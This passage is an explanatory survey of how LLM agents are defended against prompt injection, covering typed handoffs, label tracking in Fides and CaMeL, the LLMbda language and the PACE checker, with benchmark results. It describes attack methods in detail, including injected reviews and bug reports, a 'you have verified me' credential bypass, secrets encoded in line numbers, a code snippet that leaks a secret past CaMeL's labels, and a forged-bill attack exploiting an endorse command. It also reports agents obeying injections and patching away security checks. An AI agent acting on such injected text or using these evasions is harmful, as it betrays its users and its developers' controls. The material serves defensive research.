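The method suits a developer who is building an agent for one job and can design the handoff for it. Unlike type-directed agents, CaMeL has to handle whatever the user requests and sometimes has to stop for the user's permission.

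Jacob and colleagues let information flow freely from the planner to the reader because the reader cannot act. This can leak data if the reader's free text later leaves the system. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) models an agent whose reader sees the user's private notes along with a stranger's email. An injection makes the reader copy the notes into an answer that the agent was going to send anyway, so the notes leak even though the planner has done nothing wrong. A developer therefore has to limit what the reader is given or check what its opaque variables contain before they leave the system.

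### A shopper, a scheduler and a bug fixer

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A user asks for an item with certain features at a certain price, and the agent searches, opens product pages and buys something. WebShop has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. For the attack, they ended one review of the right product with a claim that the item was a banned substance and an order to leave the page. In the defended version, the reader gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner uses the median of each score and the number of reviews.

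The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Its reader turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from the one-hour slots in a week. Other useful details, such as the topic or a video link, go into an opaque variable. The planner compares the times with the user's calendar and either accepts one or proposes others. A third model, which has no access to the calendar, writes the reply from the user's original request and the proposed times. In the test, the other person demanded the whole calendar by email, and an attack counted as successful if a secret code from the event descriptions appeared in a reply.

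The bug-fixing agent repairs software from reports that the public can file. Its reader uses the report and a read-only copy of the code to locate the fault. It then returns a list of code regions, each made up of a file, two line numbers and a role from a preset list, such as code that the faulty part may call or code that depends on it. The planner can edit the code and run the tests, but never receives the report. The attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file.

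| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (revised version) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains for shopping and scheduling are probably noise. The shopping scores are low because the benchmark is hard. It counts a task as passed only if the agent gets full marks in at least three of five runs.

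The zeros are weak evidence by themselves, since each test used a prewritten attack that nobody adapted to the defence. But Jacob and colleagues ran the attacks mainly to confirm what the design should guarantee. A better attack on these agents would look for a permitted value that does harm instead of trying to get an instruction through to the planner.

### Why bug fixing loses most

A review can naturally be reduced to a score, and a meeting suggestion to a time, but a bug report contains more than a location. It usually describes what the program did, what it should have done and how to reproduce the fault. Suppose a user reports that a date function gives the wrong week number in years that begin on a Friday. The handoff can identify the function but can't include the detail about Fridays. The planner then has to find the fault in code that may look reasonable, and work out what the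 correct behaviour would be.

Jacob and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Their test bugs come from real projects, where the plain-language description matters for both finding and fixing the bug.

A richer handoff seems to help. In the 2025 version, the reader returned only one file and some line numbers, and the agent fixed 14.6% of the bugs, compared with 49.7% without the defense. It kept about 29% of its undefended performance, while the revised agent keeps about 66%. The undefended score also rose to 68.3% in the revised version, so something besides the handoff must have changed, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the handoff.

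A developer could add more fields, such as a preset list of common kinds of bug. Each one would give the planner a little more information about the report, but would also give an attacker a few more values to choose from.

### How many bits a handoff carries

The capacity of a handoff follows from the formula log₂ *k*, where *k* is now the number of different handoffs the planner could receive. *NIFuzz* (2025) uses the same count to measure how much a program's output can reveal in a single run. The three agents differ a great deal:

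- Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, so each review carries at most 6.9 bits.
- The calendar has nine one-hour slots on each of seven days. One choice out of 63 carries just under 6 bits.
- In a repository of 5,000 files with 2,000 lines each, naming a file takes 12.3 bits, each line number takes 11, and the role adds two or three. One region therefore carries about 37 bits, and ten regions carry about 370 bits, or 46 bytes.

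Processing the values before they reach the planner can reduce the amount of information that gets through. Twenty reviews together carry about 138 bits, but if ordinary code computes the medians, the planner receives only two numbers and a count, however many reviews there are.

Allowing lists can increase the capacity. If the calendar reader may return any number of different slots in any order, instead of a single slot, the capacity rises from 6 bits to about 291, partly because the order also carries information. Sorting the list reduces the capacity to 63 bits, one for whether each slot is on the list. Also limiting the list to three slots reduces it to just over 15 bits. These restrictions would not hinder an honest correspondent, who rarely needs to suggest more than three slots.

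Integers need limits as well. An integer with no length limit can encode any text, for example by using two digits for each letter. A decimal number stored in the usual 64 bits has room for about eight characters. The line numbers 68, 69, 76, 69, 84, 69 spell DELETE in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters. A long enough series of integers can therefore spell out an instruction, although Jacob and colleagues argue that integers cannot convey one.

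A planner is unlikely to read line numbers as letters, and an attack would work only if it also obeyed the resulting text. But the method is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves, and a long enough list brings that dependence back. A range check on every number and a length cap on every list are easy to write. The code that receives the shopping agent's scores should limit them to 0 to 10, since the reader may ignore the instruction in its prompt.

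Fixed choices are the most predictable, provided the developer sets them in advance. If the list comes from a web page, such as the names of products on sale, an attacker can write an instruction as a product name. The bug-fixing agent has a milder version of this problem. Its reader returns a file's position in a list, but trusted code converts that position to a file name, which the planner reads. The design therefore depends on no attacker having named a file in the repository.

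*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced Fides, ranks data types by how much information they can hold, so that a policy can make an exception for those that can hold very little.

### Short hints in ordinary language

A short piece of text might keep more of a bug report than numbers can. Some of the same researchers tried this a year later in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), where the reader follows the planner's progress and can send a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. They reason that a useful hint about the next step can be short, whereas attacks on the strongest models tend to be long. A detector also checks each hint, and the system reminds the planner to treat hints as background information.

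With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent, but each repair cost about twice as much. An agent whose reader could send nothing fixed none of the bugs.

Hu and colleagues then attacked the system with knowledge of its design. They used an automated search to find persuasive hints and put text in the bug report telling the reader to copy the hints out, which it did every time. A hostile hint got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 runs, and in 11 of these (4.7% of all runs) the planner carried out the attacker's command. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks worked. Success therefore seems to have been largely a matter of chance, so an attacker who can file more bug reports is more likely to succeed at least once.

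The two systems have similar capacities. A 100-character hint using only letters and spaces carries about 475 bits, compared with about 370 for ten code regions. Hints are sent repeatedly, so the gap widens over a whole run. The difference in form matters more, because a model can act on an English sentence directly but would first have to decode a list of line numbers. A bit count measures how many different messages an attacker can send, so it is a poor guide to how readily the planner will follow them.

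Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. A developer can choose between an agent that fixes nearly every bug it otherwise would, with a measured risk of a successful attack, and one that fixes considerably fewer but cannot receive an instruction from the report. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer hints raised both the share of bugs fixed and the share of attacks that worked.

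### Every permitted value must be acceptable

A narrow handoff stops an attacker from sending instructions. It is safe only if the attacker also cannot do harm by picking one of the permitted values. Let *V* be the set of handoffs that pass the check on form, *c* what the planner knows from trusted sources, and *a*(*c*, *v*) the action it takes on receiving *v*. The requirement is that

for every *v* in *V*, *a*(*c*, *v*) is acceptable even if *v* is false.

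In this test, the developer assumes that the attacker chooses *v* and asks what the worst outcome could be. The test does not depend on what the attacker writes or how likely the reader is to be fooled.

An assistant that sorts mail into eight categories passes, since the worst outcome is a misfiled message. It fails if one category is "overdue bill" and the planner pays overdue bills automatically, even though the handoff still carries only three bits. The calendar agent does fairly well because the planner checks every suggested time against the user's own calendar, so the worst outcome is a meeting at an awkward hour with someone the user had agreed to meet. The bug-fixing agent is harder to judge safe. An attacker can use a bug report to direct the planner to any lines in the repository, including the password-checking code, and imply that something there needs changing.

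A single yes-or-no answer can be dangerous. Dongol gives the example of a customer-support agent that must check a customer's identity before revealing order details. The planner shows the reader the incoming email and the correct credential, such as a name and postcode, and asks whether the email contains it. If the reader answers yes, the planner sends the details. An attacker who knows no credentials can get any customer's order details by writing "you have verified me" in the email, which leads the reader to answer yes.

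Models can be fooled this way. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players protect an account with a prompt that contains a secret access code, and other players try to get in. Typing "[correct password]" got past 43 of the defences in the game's records. Dongol chose those 43 because they failed, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

The fix is to have the reader extract the credential from the email, without seeing the correct one, and have ordinary code compare the two. This handoff carries far more than one bit, but it is much safer. An attacker who fools the reader can make it return any name and postcode, but the code refuses the request unless they match, so the attacker has to know or guess the correct ones to get the details. When a decision can be reduced to a comparison, the reader should extract the facts and code should make the decision.

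Deciding which effects of untrusted text are acceptable usually takes judgement. Dongol proposes a standard that doesn't need a separate policy for each task. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of text, but never obeys instructions in that text. The real agent has "relative integrity" if, for anything an attacker can make it do, some untrusted text could make the imaginary agent do the same, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose the task is to pay an invoice. The standard allows an injection that changes the payee to Mallory, because an invoice made out to Mallory would have the same result. It rules out an injection that adds a second payment, because no invoice would make the imaginary agent pay twice.

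This standard is a useful minimum, but it would approve the forged Acme invoice. Dongol accepts that consequence and places the fault in the plan. The standard also approves the support agent, since an honest customer with the right credential would receive the same reply. Dongol catches that case with a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the imaginary agent to reproduce each leak along with the actions that accompany it. The support agent has this property if and only if the reader never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. A single email that opens every customer's record breaks that condition.

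Values that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A delivery date and an address might each be fine, but together they could send a parcel to an empty house. *PerMIT* (2026), which applies isolation to an agent's stored memory, acknowledges that isolation can't guarantee that typed values will be appropriate when they are later combined. The test therefore has to cover all the values in a handoff together and, for an agent that runs for weeks, the values across a sequence of handoffs.

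### Taking the median of many readers

The shopping agent combines many scores, which limits the harm a false one can do. In one version of the map-reduce pattern, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining the readers' answers without a language model, using an operation that tolerates tampering with individual inputs. The median is one such operation.

Suppose nine people score a product 3, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The mean and the median are both 7. If a hostile reviewer makes the reader return 0 in place of one of the 9s, the mean falls to 6 but the median stays at 7. If hostile reviewers turn the four highest scores into 0s, the median drops to 3, the lowest score from an honest reviewer. Five hostile reviewers could set the median to 0 or any other score they chose.

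A hostile minority can therefore move the median only within the range of honest ratings, while a hostile majority controls it completely. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews are honest. That seems reasonable for a popular product but less so for one with three reviews, where two hostile reviews are enough to control the median. The researchers pass the number of reviews to the planner so that it can treat small samples with caution.

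The protection also depends on running the reader separately on each review. If one call processed all nine, an injection in a single review could change every score.

### False answers in the right form

A hostile reviewer can produce a low score without an injection by writing a scathing review, which the reader then accurately reports as scathing. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model, the list of attacks that a defence is supposed to stop. Their example is an agent that trades shares according to the mood on social media. Restricting it to typed values won't stop someone from flooding the site with gloomy posts about a company.

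They argue that deception is a different problem from prompt injection, and the argument has some merit, since deception fools people too. But the distinction may not matter much to the user. As with branch steering, the attacker gets what they want by supplying a false answer to a question the planner was already going to ask.

An attacker can manipulate a repair agent just by lying in a bug report. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 misleading reports, many with the help of language models, and gave them to an undefended repair agent. In 46 cases the agent produced the patch the attacker wanted. Fourteen of the reports tried to get it to undo an earlier security fix, and 13 succeeded. One complained that a new safety check in Django, a popular web framework, was rejecting legitimate pages, and suggested removing it. It reads like an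 ordinary complaint. The best filter on incoming reports stopped only 47% of the attacks, and checks on the finished patches caught 58%.

A typed handoff would probably have stopped some of these attacks. The planner would have received the location of the safety check without the complaint about it, and might well have seen nothing wrong with the code. But the handoff still implies that the location contains a bug, and a planner told to fix a bug may weaken the check just to produce a patch. Nobody has tried this attack on the typed version, so its success rate is unknown.

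Independent evidence is the better protection against false values. The calendar planner can check the calendar, and the bug-fixing planner can read the code and run the tests. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the planner could usually check a hostile hint against the code and went on to find the real bug. The shopping agent has less evidence because it can't try the product. Przymus and colleagues point out that tests also have gaps, especially around security fixes, so a patch that removes a safety check may pass them all.

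### What a proposed meeting time reveals

The calendar agent leaks information even when everyone is honest. Each time slot it proposes shows the other person that the user is free then, and each refusal suggests that the user is busy. No scheduling agent can avoid this altogether. Jacob and colleagues tested only for a code hidden in the event descriptions, so their 0% result doesn't cover what the times themselves reveal.

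A correspondent who keeps declining the agent's proposed times could learn which hours are free and which are busy. The simulated calendars have 63 slots and between 10 and 30 events, so at most 53 slots are free. If the agent offers three new times after each refusal, 18 replies are enough to reveal every free slot and, by elimination, every busy one. This pattern is at most 63 bits and contains no names or topics, but it could show that the calendar's owner is away every Thursday afternoon. A limit on the number of replies, enforced by ordinary code, would restrict the leak with little inconvenience to honest users.

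The agent has another gap, which a test of single conversations would miss. When the two sides agree on a time, the opaque description from the other person's emails goes into the user's calendar, which the planner reads the next time it arranges a meeting. Unless the system hides the description from the planner, an instruction that the handoff kept out during the first conversation could reach the planner during the next.

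Researchers measured the privacy cost of automated scheduling long before language models could do it. One method, which *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2016) describes, counts how far an exchange narrows down the times when a person might be available. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, use a related score, which adds up how far an observer's belief about each slot moves from an even guess between free and busy. A score of 0 means that the observer learned nothing. They ran four scheduling programs that exchange only typed messages, with no language model involved, on 45 tasks in which every slot was equally easy to clear:

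| Program | What participants send | Meetings scheduled | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to the organiser | 100% | 12.40 |
| DSM, set for the best schedule | Scores for a broad set of offered slots | 100% | 25.05 |
| DSM, set for privacy | Scores for a narrow set of offered slots | 45.8% | 0.00 |
| SD-MAP | Only the status of each proposed slot | 62.2% | 0.12 |

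The two programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule a large share of the meetings. The other two scheduled all of them, but one revealed about twice as much as the other, so some leakage is unnecessary. Zou and colleagues also found that saying too little can make outcomes less fair. GPT-5.4 Mini rarely mentioned how inconvenient a change would be for its user, and in tasks where some commitments were harder to move than others, the inconvenience was shared less fairly than with any other model they tested.

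## Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

A typed handoff has to be designed for one job, but a general assistant combines mail, files and web pages in ways nobody planned. Dynamic label tracking handles these combinations by labelling each piece of data as the agent reads it, working out labels for everything derived from it, and checking the labels just before each tool call. CaMeL's tags are one version of this method, and Microsoft's Fides applies it to agents that choose their actions one at a time.

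### Two labels on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced Fides, in which each label has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two values with reader sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, the result is untrusted if either value is untrusted, and only people in both sets, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, may read it. This applies Denning's rule for combined records to both trust and secrecy.

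Ordinary code can track which inputs went into a sum, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation shaped a language model's answer. The answer therefore takes the combined label of everything in the conversation.

Two policies cover most tools. An integrity policy allows an action with serious consequences, such as deleting mail, only if its label is trusted. A confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only to people among the data's readers. The table follows the labels through the password-reset attack, in an assistant whose designer has chosen to trust authenticated mail from the user's bank:

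| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the unread mail | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The assistant reads a password-reset email from the bank | Trusted, {user, bank} | Trusted, {user, bank} |
| The assistant reads the stranger's message | Untrusted, {user, stranger} | Untrusted, {user} |
| The model tries to forward the reset email to the stranger | Untrusted, {user} | The call never runs |

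Forwarding the email to the stranger breaks both policies, because the decision came from an untrusted conversation and the stranger is not a permitted reader. Deleting the reset email would break only the integrity policy. Showing the user a summary would break neither, so the assistant can still finish the task.

The confidentiality policy also catches leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some neglected emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply.

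If the user types "forward the bank's email to my accountant", the assistant should comply, even though the accountant is not among the email's permitted readers. Fides can allow this when the conversation is still trusted, because the decision to release the data must then have come from the user. An attacker's text cannot trigger the release, because it makes the conversation untrusted. Security researchers call this property robust declassification.

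All of this depends on labelling data correctly at the start. In May 2026, Microsoft added Fides as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that any source the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Broad labels can also be wrong. GitHub's label-aware server marks everything in a private code repository as trusted, which would include a hostile bug report pasted in by a colleague.

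### How one email taints a conversation

In the table, the conversation's label only gets stricter. After the stranger's message arrives, the assistant can't delete a newsletter or accept a meeting, even if the user asked for those actions at the start and the message was harmless. It also can't send the stranger a "thank you", because the model that wrote the reply had also read the bank's email. This problem is called over-tainting, and it makes simple label tracking impractical for many tasks.

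One remedy is to find the few messages that influenced an answer, regenerate the answer from those alone, and give it their less strict label. Fides keeps material with stricter labels out of the conversation. When a tool returns a result, Fides checks the label of each part and puts the part into an opaque variable only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. For an email from a stranger, the planner might see a date stamped by the mail server while the subject and body stay hidden.

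As in Willison's design, the planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without seeing it, or have a reader process it. A policy can set separate rules for each argument of a tool call. For example, when the planner sends a summary to a colleague, the policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

Unlike in Willison's design, the planner can also read the contents. The conversation then takes on their label, and the planner loses access to some tools. Some tasks need this because the agent has to see some of the contents to decide what to do next. The planner may read a whole hostile email, and the policies then limit what it can do afterwards.

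A compromise is to let the planner see only a small answer drawn from the untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The reader returns yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, a second call to the reader extracts the meeting details into a variable, which is passed to the calendar without the planner seeing its contents. The planner has still seen untrusted data, but Fides records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can make an exception for yes-or-no answers.

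### What Fides guarantees and how it performs

For confidentiality, the Fides researchers prove a property called explicit secrecy. For a fixed sequence of agent steps, *g* is the combined effect of those steps on stored data. If two starting states have the same public data, applying *g* to each must give results that also have the same public data, so secret values can't flow into public ones through those steps.

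The definition deliberately excludes the reasons the agent took that path. An assistant that sends a routine reply only when the private mail mentions a merger therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, even though the reply reveals the merger. Noninterference would rule this out, but it would also forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private, which the researchers considered too restrictive. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or message length.

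The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's standard attacks. An undefended GPT-4o agent carried out 152 injected tasks. Fides with its policies off carried out 21, because the planner sometimes revealed hostile text and obeyed it. With the policies on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected these and discounted them because they were calls that the policy blocked or actions that it deliberately allows.

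The policies stop many legitimate tasks too. This table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, policies but no hiding | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, Fides | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, Fides | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

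Hiding data in variables recovers much of what over-tainting loses, except in travel tasks. There, the policies let many tools run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding brought little benefit. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, mostly closed that gap. Both models date from 2024, so a current planner would presumably handle variables even better.

Even a better model couldn't complete all the banking tasks under Fides, because several ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which Fides blocks by design. Fides also let through at least one task for a dubious reason. The user wanted the password changed if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner couldn't see the transaction descriptions, so it judged by the amounts alone, found one that seemed high and changed the password.

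The figure of zero also depends on a lenient payment policy. In these tests, the policy for sending money checks that the planner decided on the payment in a trusted conversation, but does not check the labels on the account number and the amount. The forged Acme invoice would therefore pass. A stricter policy would block it, but would again block genuine invoices too.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

A label system can also fail because its tracking has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands found two such gaps in CaMeL (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026).

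The first involves a branch that the program does not take. CaMeL correctly blocks a plan that sends an email inside "if secret", since the email would reveal the secret. This version gets around the check with two extra variables, both public at the start:

```
a = True
b = True
if secret: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send("yes")
```

CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only when it runs a line that changes the variable. The two possible runs go like this:

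| | If the secret is true | If the secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| Third line | *a* becomes false and secret | Skipped, so *a* stays true and public |
| Fourth line | Skipped, so *b* stays true and public | *b* becomes false but stays public |
| Fifth line | The program sends "yes" | The program sends nothing |

In both runs, *b* ends up equal to the secret but is still labelled "public", and the email goes out exactly when the secret is true. As in Denning's example of an assignment that never happens, skipping a line can reveal as much as running it. The trick goes back to a 1974 paper on secure programs by J. S. Fenton.

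The usual fix is to stop the program when it is about to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here, the program would stop at the third line if the secret were true and finish otherwise, and it would send no email in either case. But someone who can tell whether the program finished still learns the secret, so the fix reduces the leak without eliminating it.

CaMeL's second leak comes from that remaining bit. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter calls the planner again, and this outer loop does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can reveal one bit to the planner without labelling it secret. Twenty attempts are enough to reveal a six-digit login code if each plan is written so that a policy blocks it exactly when the login code is in the upper half of the remaining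 range. CaMeL censors the error messages that go back to the planner, but without a proof that this is enough.

An outside attacker would have trouble using either leak, because the planner would have to write the leaking program and it never reads untrusted text. The planner does read tool descriptions, so a malicious one is one possible way to influence it. Garby and colleagues found another flaw that seems more likely to cause problems by accident. When a plan inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted, and programs routinely build messages that way.

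### Proving that labels hold

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out mistakes of this kind. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can start a separate conversation, clear it and return to the old one, so a developer can recreate the separation of planner and reader inside the program. Code that a model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so a plan written after the model reads a hostile email is untrusted from its first line.

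The researchers prove that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem applies when two starting situations look the same to an observer who is allowed to see only data up to a certain label. For example, two mailboxes might differ only in their private mail. If the program always finishes, each result the observer might see at the end has the same probability in both situations. The theorem uses probabilities because models answer partly at random. It also covers integrity, so changing the text of an untrusted email cannot change anything that still has a trusted label.

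The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", which means that it does not cover whether the program finishes. A program can fail to finish by running forever or because a label check stops it, and either may depend on a secret. The theorem does limit how much this can distort the rest. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the probabilities of not finishing in the two situations. The statistical distance Δ between the two sets of visible outcomes, a standard measure that is 0 when they are identical, satisfies

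Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

An agent that rarely stops early therefore reveals little through its finished runs. Someone who can restart the program many times and watch whether it stops early could still collect a secret bit by bit, as with CaMeL's retry loop. In LLMbda, however, the agent's own retry loop can run inside the language, where error messages keep their labels.

In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, an error caused by untrusted data would make the next plan untrusted, and an untrusted plan can't send money. Randori therefore tests its code on invented data first, corrects it until it works, and then runs it on the real account. The tests can't leak private information because the invented data contains none, but they miss errors that only the real data would cause.

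The proof covers more of the working system than usual. Garby and colleagues wrote both the interpreter and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the theorem applies to the program that actually calls the model. The theorem assumes that the tools and their data are part of that program, which is true of a simulated bank but not of a real one.

### Endorsing a hostile file

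Under strict noninterference, an agent could never pay a bill that arrived in an untrusted file. LLMbda has a command, "endorse", that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A cautious program would endorse only the reader's choice from a fixed list of mail categories, since that gives the email's author very little influence. Fides makes its exception for small answers for the same reason. Garby and colleagues object that in Fides a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a real leak. In LLMbda, an endorsement is a line in the program, so a reviewer can search for it.

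Endorsement weakens only the integrity guarantee. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected no matter which untrusted inputs the attacker chooses or how the program relabels them. A command that relaxed secrecy instead would be declassification, and the corresponding theorem would show that integrity stays protected.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There are 16 tasks and nine attacks, and they ran each pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. All but two resisted the attack. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, with its policies on and off, although some of the attacked runs did not finish:

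| System | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 tasks, the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies are well within the margin of error. Turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halves the number of tasks it completes, while Randori's label checks are always on. But Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and can bypass some of those with its endorse command, so the comparison doesn't show that sounder tracking reduces task completion less. Removing the endorse command lowered Randori's score from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2%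 with MiMo-v2.5.

The total of 1,296 also makes the result look better than it is. In about two thirds of the pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would use, so writing the plan first is normally enough to stop it. In the remaining third, where a plan could plausibly serve the attacker, two of 423 runs failed.

Even on the easy two thirds of tasks, CaMeL without policies was not completely safe. One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. The plan then already contained every possible action, so the guarantee that untrusted data can't add actions to it gave no protection.

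Both attacks that beat Randori used the same trick. The user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

```
text = read_file("bill.txt")
bill = endorse(ask_reader("Find the payee and the amount", text))
send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

This attack doesn't violate the theorem. Under the theorem, untrusted data can't affect trusted data unless the program endorses it, and the second line endorses it. The planner wrote that line before seeing the file, so the attacker benefited from the endorsement without causing it. Without the endorsement, the agent would refuse both the false bill and the real one, because they have the same labels. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, reports a successful attack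 of the same kind in its tests.

A label records where data came from but doesn't show whether the data is true. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes between data that influences an action and data that supports it. For example, a forged bill can influence a payment without justifying it.

A planner can also endorse too freely, and LLMbda doesn't prevent that by itself. Garby and colleagues suggest limits that developers could add, such as endorsing only values from a short list or preventing endorsed code from producing code that contains endorsements. The first limit would have stopped both successful attacks, but it would probably have blocked the benign version of the task too.

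### Estimating what influenced an action

Exact tracking assumes that everything a model has read may have influenced everything it writes, though often most of it had no effect. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system designed to estimate the actual influence by examining the log of an agent's run after the run is over.

It first maps where each piece of outside content went, including anything the agent stored and retrieved in a later session. It then checks each sensitive action for traces of that content, comparing both wording and meaning. In one test case, a web page contains an instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, rewritten in an analyst's language. The rewritten note shares no phrases with the original but keeps the diagnosis and treatment, so comparing meanings can find them.

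If the outside content left no trace, NeuroTaint replaces it with something neutral and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can catch a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to the attacker's server, even though the findings contain none of the attacker's words.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built for the purpose. About 92% of the flows NeuroTaint flagged were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of Fides.

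The comparison measures how accurately a system identifies real influence, which Fides doesn't try to do. Fides flags an honest research report that draws on a web page in the same way as the leaked patient note, because both follow a path from an untrusted page to a report. That counts against Fides on TaintBench, but it lets Fides avoid judging what the text means. Cai and colleagues count Fides as missing the attack in the poisoned search result, but a Fides policy that allows the sending tool only in trusted conversations would block the call without establishing what caused it. Fides's failure to follow data between sessions is more serious, because its labels disappear unless something stores them with the data.

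NeuroTaint also can't prevent harm, because it traces flows only after they happen. An investigator could use it to find which web page led to the theft of a file, for example. If a developer used similar estimates to decide which actions to allow, about 6% of harmful flows would get through on TaintBench, and attackers could look for wording that raises that share. The estimates seem better suited to finding missing labels and explaining incidents than to replacing the checks.

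### Checking an action against the user's request

Over-tainting is most harmful when something the agent has read causes the system to block an action the user plainly asked for. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by checking what the user authorised as well as where the data came from.

PACE makes both checks just before a tool runs. For the first, it keeps a graph of where the data in each call came from. If an unsafe action depends on an untrusted source, or would carry protected data out, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the connection, which usually means blocking the call. For the second, it turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, with limits on details such as the resources and amount of money involved. It builds this list only from the user's own words, so nothing the agent reads can add to it. For example, a request to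 summarise unread mail doesn't authorise forwarding any of it.

Li and colleagues also explain why inspecting a tool before installation can't replace these checks. Suppose two versions of an add-on have the same interface and the same code, which always sends an email. They differ only in the written description that instructs the model what to put in the email. One specifies a standard greeting, and the other a password copied from the conversation. If an inspection method can't tell the two versions apart, a safe rule has to require checks on both when they run. The argument doesn't apply to a method that can distinguish them, but an attacker can phrase a description in many ways.

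Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. In 79 comparisons with other defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate 62 times and tied for the lowest 14 times. It lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent, a much smaller loss than with Fides or CaMeL on AgentDojo.

However, their proof doesn't cover the version they tested. In the proved version, a call that the first check blocks stays blocked. The tested version can restore the call if the second check finds that the user authorised it, and can also repair a call and run it without checking it again. This is probably much of the reason the system loses little usefulness, but restoring a call also restores the connection that the first check had cut. When the researchers switched off parts of the system, they found that most of the security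 came from the check on authorised effects.

They also let an automated attacker adapt to the defence. The attacker failed in all 30 attempts to make the agent do something the user hadn't authorised. That is encouraging, but 30 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Li and colleagues also don't claim noninterference. PACE searches outgoing data for secrets in a fixed set of encodings, so it can miss a secret that has been paraphrased or split into pieces.

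An attack that stays within the user's request, such as the forged Acme invoice, would be harder to stop, because the user authorised a payment without giving the account number. A spending limit would at least cap the loss.

### Leaks through ordinary requests

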